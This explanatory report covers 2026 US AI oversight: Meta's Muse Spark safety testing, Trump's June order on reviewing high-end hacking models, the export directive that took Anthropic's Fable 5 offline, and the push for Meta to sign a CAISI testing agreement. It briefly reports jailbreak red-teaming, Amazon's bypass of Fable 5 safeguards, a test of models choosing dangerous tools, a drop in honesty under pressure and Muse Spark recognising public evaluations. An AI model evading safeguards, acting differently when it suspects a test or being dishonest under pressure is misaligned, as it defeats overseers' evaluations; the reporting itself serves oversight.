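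The ratings apply only to the way Meta released Muse Spark, as a chat assistant. Meta did not test what someone could do by training the model further, since users did not have the weights. Meta also put off a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new biological weapons.

### The Contemplating mode

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, assesses a mode in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. The report keeps all the earlier risk ratings. With this mode, scores rose from 55.7% to 60.9% on a test about human pathogens and from 87.3% to 93.7% on finding errors in laboratory protocols, but fell slightly on a test of molecular biology. Refusals on BioTIER fell from 98.0% to 95.4%, and the score on a test of honesty under pressure from 89.1% to 82.5%.

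Meta ran fewer tests this time and did not repeat the 44 tasks behind the high-risk finding. It also did not repeat most of the hacking tests, reasoning that a chat assistant without access to users' tools could not carry out a cyberattack. It tried a parallel set-up on some of the hardest puzzles, with budgets from $10 to $500 per puzzle, but repeated attempts by ordinary Muse Spark solved more of them at every budget. This is decent evidence that the new mode had not made the model better at hacking for the same money. The evidence on biological risk is weaker, because Meta had no new results on the tasks most directly connected to weapons.

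### Who else tested Muse Spark

Besides Apollo and Irregular, Meta gave access to a team from HandshakeAI, which spent about 149 hours trying to break the safeguards by hand, focusing on crime, self-harm and suicide. Nine of the team's 58 attempts on Meta AI succeeded. After Meta made changes, 2 of 34 further attempts succeeded. Scale AI ran a private test of resistance to harmful requests, in which Muse Spark did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro but worse than versions of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Scale AI is not a fully independent tester, because Meta owns almost half of it and Wang used to run it.

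SecureBio helped create several of the biology tests, and Deloitte and Frontier Design were among the consultants. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes another test, PropensityBench, which researchers at the university developed with Scale AI and others. The test gives a model simulated access to dangerous tools and measures how often the model chooses them. Meta used it before launching Muse Spark, which chose the dangerous tools less often than leading rival models did.

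None of these organisations is a government body. The report's chapters on catastrophic risks and jailbreaks mention CAISI and its British counterpart only when describing methods. Both institutes use Cybench, and Meta copied the set-up of one DNA test from work they published in 2024.

### What CAISI could add

A footnote in Meta's own framework states that assessing some catastrophic risks will "necessarily include working with government officials" because of what they know. Nuclear weapons are an obvious example. Meta has no risk threshold for them yet, on the grounds that materials are harder to get than expert knowledge, and the relevant science is largely secret. Officials might also help with the question that divided Meta's biology and chemistry experts. Officials who know what real groups have attempted and where those groups failed can better judge whether a 70% answer would have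 made a difference.

CAISI would also have no stake in the launch. Meta did not obviously hide bad news, since it rated its own model high risk and published many comparisons that it lost. But its summaries can be generous. Meta says Muse Spark matched or beat its peers on all but one of five biological design tasks, while its chart shows the model behind GPT-5.4 on all five, scoring 60 to GPT-5.4's 100 on one of them. An outside tester could correct such summaries, but the public might never see the corrections, because CAISI does not usually publish its results on American models.

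CAISI could probably add most by comparing Muse Spark with rival models. Meta could not run the 44 weapons tasks on other companies' closed models, because that would have meant sending those companies sensitive material. It also had to leave Claude out of most of the biology comparisons because Claude refused too many questions. CAISI had access to several developers' models, so it could have found out whether Muse Spark was unusually dangerous or whether every leading model would get the same high rating.

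Other CAISI tests would mostly have repeated Meta's. Both organisations use Cybench, GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, and another round of hacking tests would probably have confirmed that Muse Spark was behind its rivals. That confirmation would still have been useful after the Llama 4 episode. CAISI's unpublished tests might also be harder for the model to recognise, since it flagged public tests as possible evaluations much more often.

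An agreement could also cover later models, and Meta described Muse Spark as a small first step towards larger ones. Meta hoped to publish the weights of one of these larger models. If it did, it could no longer rely on the refusals and monitoring it had used to justify releasing Muse Spark.

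## Early June 2026: the executive order and the directive to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable hacking models early. Ten days later his commerce secretary sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to switch off its two newest models worldwide. The two actions had different legal foundations, though people arguing about them later often treated them as one policy. The order called for a voluntary procedure, while the directive relied on a 2018 export-control law.

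### The order Trump declined to sign

The White House had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May, and technology executives were already on their way to Washington when Trump called it off. Under the draft order, companies could voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support.

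Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the draft and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks then told Trump that voluntary vetting would be a de facto licensing regime and delay new models. He also feared that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

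Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the signing. One of Axios' sources thought the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case he would have needed little persuading.

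Officials had also been arguing about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead through CAISI, but so did the intelligence agencies want the job, and they had classified information and hacking expertise that CAISI's staff might lack. An industry source asked why the Treasury would take a leading role in fixing software flaws, and whether a company that gave the US government a model for 90 days could still share it with allied governments for their own tests. A week before the planned signing, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

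Some of Trump's supporters wanted stricter rules than the draft contained. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters published the day after the cancellation, 79% favoured government testing before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, commissioned the poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

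Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed an order without a ceremony. It kept many features of the draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The government's window shrank from 90 days to 30, which A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls the most significant change and a compromise between the administration's factions. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had hastily dismantled the year before.

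### What section 3 provides

Most of the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the defence of computer networks. For example, it creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Section 3, on new AI models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a test and design a framework for reviewing models. They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The order does not mention CAISI.

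The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a certain threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the White House science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. The word "determination" could refer only to the choice of threshold, but lawyers at Ropes & Gray describe the NSA as the gatekeeper. The order does not list the commerce secretary among the officials to consult at this step.

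Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet them, and the public cannot comment on them as it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Ropes & Gray adds that a foreign developer might face trouble in its own country for submitting a model to an American intelligence agency. But secrecy can also be useful, for the same reason that CAISI keeps some of its own tests private.

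The definition of a covered frontier model does not consider biological or chemical weapons, which were the reason for Muse Spark's high-risk rating. Muse Spark's hacking scores were modest, so it would probably have fallen outside section 3. This was uncertain in June because the threshold did not yet exist, but an administration official told Axios that month that models other than Mythos were not national security threats because they had not passed the bar set by Mythos.

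Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the risk of misuse by insiders would apply to that access. The developer and the government could together choose which trusted partners would receive the model early.

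Early access is meant to let defenders, such as banks and electricity companies, use a covered model to find and fix holes in their own software before attackers have a similar tool. It might also give a company an advantage over its competitors, but the order sets no criteria for choosing the partners who receive it.

Section 3 does not let the government extend the 30 days or forbid a release because of what officials find. Its last clause says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. That clause limits only section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, including the commerce secretary's authority over exports.

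### When the 30 days run

The order lets the government vet models for up to a month before their planned release to other trusted partners, which may come long before the public release. Many descriptions of the order wrongly say the period ends with the public release. O'Brien (2026) made this mistake in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, written for the Associated Press. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues repeated it in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, written for clients of the law firm Fenwick, as did Mickle, Tan and Frenkel in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, the New York Times story that made the request to Meta public. Sobhan (2026) describes the timing correctly in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

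Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks and software companies on 1 October 2026 and to the public on 15 November. The government could have the model from 1 September, 30 days before the banks and software companies and 75 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, government access would begin on 16 October, 15 days after the banks and software companies received the model.

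A review a month before a model's public release could not help decide who should receive the model first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies in April and released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, in June. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos before Anthropic expanded the group at the start of June. If officials had reviewed a model like Mythos that late, they would have seen it after all those organisations did.

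Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer less. The order sets no minimum interval between release to partners and release to the public, and it does not specify how to count the days if a developer releases straight to the public.

### The framework and a CAISI agreement compared

Both arrangements involve voluntary access to unreleased models, which helps explain why news reports often treat them as one. The table compares the order's provisions with the public terms of the CAISI agreements.

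| | CAISI agreement | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | CAISI, in the Commerce Department, with evaluators from other agencies | The Treasury, NSA and CISA design it; the NSA director decides what is covered; Commerce is only consulted |
| Risks | National security risks, including hacking and biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
| Models | Those covered by each company's unpublished agreement | Those above a classified threshold |
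| Timing | Before and after release, with no published minimum period | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Choice of early users | Not among the published terms | Developer and government choose together |
| Legal footing | Voluntary agreement between CAISI and one company | Voluntary framework under an executive order, with a clause ruling out a mandatory licence |

The order does not require a company to have a CAISI agreement to use the framework. A company could also sign with CAISI without ever having a covered model. A CAISI agreement was more relevant to Muse Spark than the framework was, because such an agreement could include biological and chemical tests.

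### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

The government had already examined Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of testing before the launch, in which the US government, its British counterpart and private testers tried to break the model's safeguards. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In an earlier Axios story, a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told officials about the planned launch several times and that they had not objected.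 No law required approval, so it is unclear what a formal approval would have looked like.

On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy first mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and that he told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

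Descriptions of the deadline vary because the government made its demand twice on Friday 12 June, first by telephone and then in writing. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, mentioning a national security threat without giving details. The New York Times' "less than 90 minutes" presumably refers to this call. The written directive arrived at 5:21pm, and users had lost access by about 10pm. But an administration official said that officials had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

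The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or giving any foreign person access to them, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the letter's threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. Americans could in principle have kept using them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

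### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations allow the department to send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia will get them. The department has sent these letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment fairly regularly, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

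Much of the legal dispute is about what counts as an export. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it.

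One possible answer is that access can give away the technology indirectly. Someone can train another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably would not make access an export. The export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States do not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the rules probably should not cover an AI model's answers just because they could be used for distillation.

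The directive also went far beyond the risk Lutnick described. The rule he cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreign person, including citizens of American allies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

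In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what standard other developers should expect. One of the Republicans was Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the CAISI bill.

### How serious was the security problem?

Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had found a narrow way around the safeguards and that the results were unremarkable. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including one from China, could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic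 had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but others could check its comparison with weaker models.

The government has not published its evidence. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing it as isolated. But Anthropic says no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. Some press accounts suggested that officials wanted safeguards nobody could get around, a standard that no leading model would have met.

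The Amazon report was probably not the only cause. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. The administration had approved 111 organisations to get Mythos, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

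Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). This appears to conflict with Transformer's report that CAISI was only peripherally involved. Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and said no such review was required.

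### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days, and they met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic described the approved users as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

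Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI rated the old safeguards that highly, it is less clear why the government needed to act so quickly.

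Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and their successors, according to a letter from Lutnick that Sobhan describes. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic offered designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and promised staff and computing power for joint testing.

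### Is the review voluntary?

Some critics thought the directive had turned a voluntary system into a compulsory one. A person familiar with the matter told Axios it was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer dare to cross the White House. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.

Lawyers writing about the order alone were more cautious. A&O Shearman warned that participation might become nearly compulsory in practice, since a company that stayed out could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Ropes & Gray expected a slower change. It said that if most developers take part, courts and customers may come to treat participation as ordinary good practice and think less of a company that refuses.

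Others objected to the discretion the order gives officials. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien he welcomed the voluntary approach but feared the government could "weaponize" the NSA director's power against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order continues the administration's habit of governing through broad executive discretion.

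The administration replies that the order forbids what its critics fear. The White House's *Fact Sheet* repeats the clause against mandatory licensing and contrasts the order with what it calls Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The White House wrote on social media on the day of the signing that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it said would chill free speech and innovation. This is an accurate description of section 3, because a developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in the order and faces no penalty under it.

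Kessler weakened that answer at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, was linking those controls to a framework that is supposed to have no penalties. His reply is much better evidence for the critics than anonymous remarks about the White House.

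Lutnick's choice of words is less telling. When the controls ended, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That sounds like licensing because Fable 5 was under a licence requirement at the time and needed the department's approval.

The directive was not a punishment for refusing a review. Anthropic had given the government Fable 5 before launch, and the order's framework did not exist yet. The episode may have made refusing a review look riskier, but it also made agreeing to one look less useful, because government testing had not protected Anthropic from a sudden reversal.

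OpenAI's experience was closer to the pressure the critics describe. The company showed the government GPT-5.6 before release and, at the government's request, limited the launch on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company thought optimal. The limit was only a request, but OpenAI received it while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline under the directive.

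The pressure is strongest on developers whose models can match Mythos at hacking. Meta had no such model on the market in June, and Kessler's later warning was about the order's pathway, not CAISI agreements. But Meta was negotiating with the department whose directive had just taken Anthropic's best models offline.

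## 23 June 2026: the request to Meta becomes public

The talks between Meta and the Commerce Department became public on Tuesday 23 June, eleven days after the directive to Anthropic. Mickle and colleagues reported in the New York Times that the administration was pressing Meta, in confidential emails, to submit its models for voluntary review. They cited four people familiar with the request, who spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss it publicly. The reporters did not say whether the four worked for the government, Meta or someone else.

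The same people said Meta's policy team was negotiating with the Commerce Department about how to proceed. The reporters thought it was unclear whether the two sides would agree.

Much of the later coverage is based on this one article. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) noted the next day that the account was based on the newspaper's reporting, with no official disclosure, and that Meta had not publicly confirmed the emails' contents.

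### What Meta and the Commerce Department said

Francis Brennan, a Meta spokesperson, told the Times that the company shared the administration's goal of American leadership on "robust and secure frontier AI". He added, "While we are working through the details, we hope to sign the agreement soon." Meta emailed the same statement to Reuters. The Commerce Department did not immediately reply to Reuters.

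Ben Kass, the department's spokesperson, told the Times that CAISI often discussed voluntary agreements with developers. He called the story "not unusual" and described such talks as "the very work CAISI is supposed to be doing".

The headline of Hale's (2026) TechRadar article puts Meta's words, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, directly before "White House calls on Meta", as if the White House had said them.

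By referring to "the agreement", Brennan confirmed that Meta was discussing a particular deal and had not signed it. He did not object to government testing, but he gave no date and made no promise. Quartz and The Next Web both wrote that Meta expected to reach an agreement, which goes a little further than Brennan did, because a company that hopes to sign can still reject the final terms.

Kass did not deny that officials were pressing Meta, but he objected to treating this as news. He described CAISI's dealings with companies in general, and neither he nor Brennan said which details were still unsettled.

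### What remained unreported

The table lists the main questions about the request and what the Times and Reuters were able to report on 23 June.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Had Meta signed an agreement? | No, but it hoped to soon | Brennan, on the record |
| Was Meta the only major US developer without one? | Yes | Unnamed people |
| Who was negotiating? | Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department | Unnamed people |
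| How did officials make the request? | In emails | Unnamed people |
| Who wrote the emails, and when did they start? | Not reported | None |
| Which models did officials want? | Not reported | None |
| What access did they want, and for how long? | Not reported | None |
| Was there a deadline? | Not reported | None |
| Was there a penalty for refusing? | Not reported, though the review was described as voluntary | None |

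The claim that Meta was the only major company without an agreement is better supported than the other claims from unnamed people, because the Commerce Department had announced the agreements with the other five companies and Brennan confirmed that Meta had none. However, the claim depends on what counts as "major", since Amazon and Nvidia also build models.

What the request could have achieved depends on which models officials wanted. Mickle and colleagues named only one Meta model, Muse Spark, and mentioned it as background, noting that it nearly matched its rivals. It had been public since April, so officials could no longer test it before release, though they could still have tested it afterwards under a CAISI agreement. If they wanted to test models before release, the request must have covered later ones. The Next Web wrote that the administration wanted Meta's "most capable" models,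 which is plausible, but the Times story refers only to Meta's models in general.

The terms are also unclear. The May agreements are the best guide to what officials probably offered Meta, but their texts are unpublished, and Meta may have asked for changes. The Times did not report that Meta had rejected any particular term. The Next Web's headline called the company "the last holdout", which suggests a refusal, but the article itself referred more cautiously to "Meta's reluctance, if that is what it is".

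Meta may also have already shown the government something informally. Two government officials told the Times that companies had been submitting models for several months as a goodwill gesture, so that intelligence and defence officials could check for national security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to early testing almost two years before, so the two officials may have meant the increase in testing that spring. If companies were sharing models out of goodwill, Meta could have done so without signing an agreement, although there is no report that it did.

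### Which arrangement Meta was asked to join

The government was almost certainly asking Meta to sign a CAISI agreement. Meta was negotiating with the department that runs CAISI, and when the Times asked that department for comment, Kass talked about CAISI's voluntary agreements. The five companies the Times contrasted with Meta were the five that had agreements with CAISI.

The framework under the June order did not exist yet, so none of those companies could have joined it. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August, 39 days after the Times story, as the deadline for federal agencies to design it. The White House finalised it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Brennan is therefore unlikely to have hoped in June to sign it soon.

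Many reports nevertheless said that Meta had not joined the order's framework. The Next Web said the June order set out the framework for the reviews, then wrote that several of Meta's rivals had "already signed on". Its examples were OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been working with the government on testing before release, and the three companies that had agreed in May to give early access. All five had made their arrangements before Trump signed the order.

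Quartz was more careful, naming CAISI as the body that would get early access to Meta's models before turning to the order. But it did not explain that these were separate arrangements, so a reader could easily assume that CAISI would carry out the order. Reuters also put the order at the end of its story without relating it to the request.

The Times story made the confusion easy. Mickle and colleagues wrote that the order "gave the government responsibility for AI reviews", although CAISI and its predecessor had been testing models for much longer. They then quoted a person involved in the process as saying it was unclear who would lead the reviews and what standards the models would have to meet. That was a fair description of the order's unfinished framework but less true of CAISI's tests. CAISI plainly led those, although it had published no standard for passing them.

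A reader who mistakenly thought the request was about the order's framework would conclude that officials wanted up to 30 days with a model and cared only about hacking. Neither condition appears in reports of the request to Meta. A CAISI agreement could also cover biological and chemical weapons.

Officials may still have seen the two arrangements as connected. The Times reported that CAISI had stepped up its efforts to take part in the model reviews. The order put other agencies in charge and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, although NIST had announced in May that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. An agreement with Meta would have given CAISI agreements with all six developers that the Times counted as major, and would presumably have strengthened its case for a larger role. This gives the Commerce Department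 a motive that has little to do with any fear about Meta's models, but it is an inference from the timing.

Officials may also have been talking to Meta separately about the framework, though the Times did not report any such discussions. The order published by the White House told officials to design the framework "with AI developers", so discussions with a company of Meta's size would have been natural. Helping to design the framework would not have meant that Meta had agreed to follow it.

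### Pressure or routine negotiation

Mickle and colleagues presented the request as the latest step in the administration's shift from a hands-off approach to closer oversight, while Kass described it as routine work. Both accounts could be partly right.

The timing is the best evidence of unusual pressure on Meta. On 23 June Anthropic's two newest models were still offline because of a directive from the department that was negotiating with Meta, so Meta's negotiators already knew what the department could do. The Next Web argued that, after the directive, an invitation to submit models looked like "the softer end of a spectrum that has a harder end". Two people told the Times it was unclear who would approve the return of Anthropic's model, or whether other companies would have to meet the same standard. That uncertainty gave Meta a reason to stay on good terms with the department, but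 also made it harder to judge what an agreement would be worth.

The threat may already have been receding, though. The Times also reported that talks between Anthropic and the administration had been productive, and that Trump had told Axios over the weekend that he no longer considered the company a security concern.

Good evidence supports Kass's version too. CAISI exists partly to make such agreements. That spring it had signed three new ones and, as Axios reported, updated the two older ones. Negotiating a sixth, with a company that had recently released a strong closed model, would be the obvious next step, and confidential emails are a normal way to negotiate. Kass had an interest in making the request sound ordinary, just as Brennan had an interest in making Meta sound cooperative, but the May agreements are evidence for Kass's version that doesn't depend on his word.

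Mickle and colleagues reported no deadline, threatened penalty or personal involvement of a cabinet member in Meta's case, any of which would be strong evidence of unusual pressure. They mentioned Anthropic's 90-minute deadline in the same article, so they were interested in such details. With four sources on the request to Meta, there is a fair chance they would have heard about an ultimatum. The lack of any such report is only moderate evidence that there was no ultimatum, because the four sources may have known just part of the correspondence, and an official can make a threat by telephone or only imply it.

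The motive for the leak is unclear because the sources' identities are unknown. If they were officials, they may have wanted to embarrass Meta by revealing that it was the only company left. If they worked for Meta, they may have wanted to show that the government was pushing the company around. They may also have simply answered a reporter's questions.

Some coverage made the dispute sound more heated than the evidence supports. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described the negotiations as "tense" and said Meta's rivals had "quietly complied". The Times story does not describe the talks that way, and NIST had announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in a press release. The word "demands" in Kuo's title is also strong for a request to join a voluntary programme.

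There was little informed comment from outside the talks that week. The Times quoted only Brennan and Kass by name. It also mentioned industry insiders who thought the fears about hacking were overblown, because the same models can defend networks as easily as attack them. That argument is about how dangerous the models are. It is a weak argument against testing them, since evaluators would need to measure a model's hacking ability to know how much it could help attackers or defenders.

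On the available evidence, the request was probably routine in content but made in unusual circumstances. CAISI wanted the kind of agreement it already had with five other companies, and Meta said publicly that it wanted to sign. But the Commerce Department was keeping a competitor's best models off the market at the time, which made it harder to treat the voluntary agreement as optional. The Next Web called the situation "one of pressure rather than penalty", which seems about right, though no one has reported an ultimatum.

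## Why Meta had not signed

Meta's only public explanation came on 23 June, when its spokesperson Francis Brennan said it was "working through the details". No executive or official appears to have said since what those details were. On 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg set out his views on AI policy in a long Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He discussed at some length how AI companies should work with the government, but mentioned neither CAISI nor the agreement.

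The other explanations come from journalists or from Meta's behaviour in other disputes. More than one of them could be true.

### Unfinished negotiations

Ben Kass of the Commerce Department supported Brennan's account, calling such talks CAISI's normal work. Anonymous sources also told Mickle and colleagues that negotiations were in progress. Meta's delay looks ordinary compared with the timing of the earlier agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed 10 months after the department announced its testing institute, and the announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came 20 months later. On 23 June, seven weeks after that announcement, Meta had still not signed.

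Meta had plenty to negotiate. The agreements NIST announced in May allow for models without safeguards and for classified testing, so Meta's lawyers would presumably want to know where the government would keep such a model, who could use it and when officials would delete it. They might also worry that the flexibility NIST advertises would let CAISI change the tests without a new signature.

The June order gave Meta another reason to wait, because it had just called for a second kind of review whose details were still undecided. Meta may have wanted to know how the two arrangements would fit together before committing to one. But no report says Meta raised this point or any of the others.

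This explanation fits almost any behaviour. A company that never intended to sign could also spend months on the details, and its spokesperson would probably say the same thing. Three competitors had accepted CAISI's terms by 5 May, so the terms were evidently acceptable to a large developer, unless CAISI offered Meta different ones. The drafts that Meta and the department exchanged would show whether the explanation is true. A prompt signature on roughly the same terms as the others would also be good evidence.

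### A late start

The Next Web suggested that the request came when it did because Meta had just released a flagship model without publishing its weights, and a government that wanted early access to frontier models would naturally turn to such a company. If that is right, Meta was the last to sign largely because officials had little reason to ask it sooner.

Timing may explain why Meta had not signed. Llama 4 had disappointed in April 2025, and Meta had nothing close to the leading models until it released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. That left less than four weeks before the May announcement to negotiate access to unreleased models. Some observers, such as Tom's Hardware, did not yet count Meta among the major frontier developers.

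The explanation works less well for 2024. On 23 July that year, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which Zuckerberg called the first frontier-level open-source AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements five weeks later. The institute had at least as much reason to test Llama before release as to test a closed model. No public record shows whether the institute asked Meta for an agreement at that time.

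Microsoft also had an agreement by May 2026, though it is better known for selling OpenAI's models than for its own, so having one of the very best models was evidently not a condition.

The date of the first email to Meta is still unknown. A late start would explain most of the delay if officials first wrote in April or May 2026, but very little if they had been asking since 2024.

### Trade secrets and the Mercor breach

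The Next Web also suggested that Meta wanted to protect its secrets. Meta spends heavily on AI, and a review would give the government an early look at its newest designs. The article added that Meta had suffered "a breach that put training secrets at risk", which would complicate any discussion of who may inspect its models.

The article did not identify the breach, but it almost certainly meant the one at Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies, because the site had used nearly the same words in an April headline. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), hackers got into Mercor by planting malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source software library, and Meta suspended its work with the company. The site reported that the attack had exposed training methods as well as personal data, and that a class action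 lawsuit concerned more than 40,000 people.

Mercor recruits specialists, from doctors to literary scholars, to help produce training data, so its records could reveal what an AI company is trying to teach its models and how. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) described the damage more cautiously, reporting that Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data.

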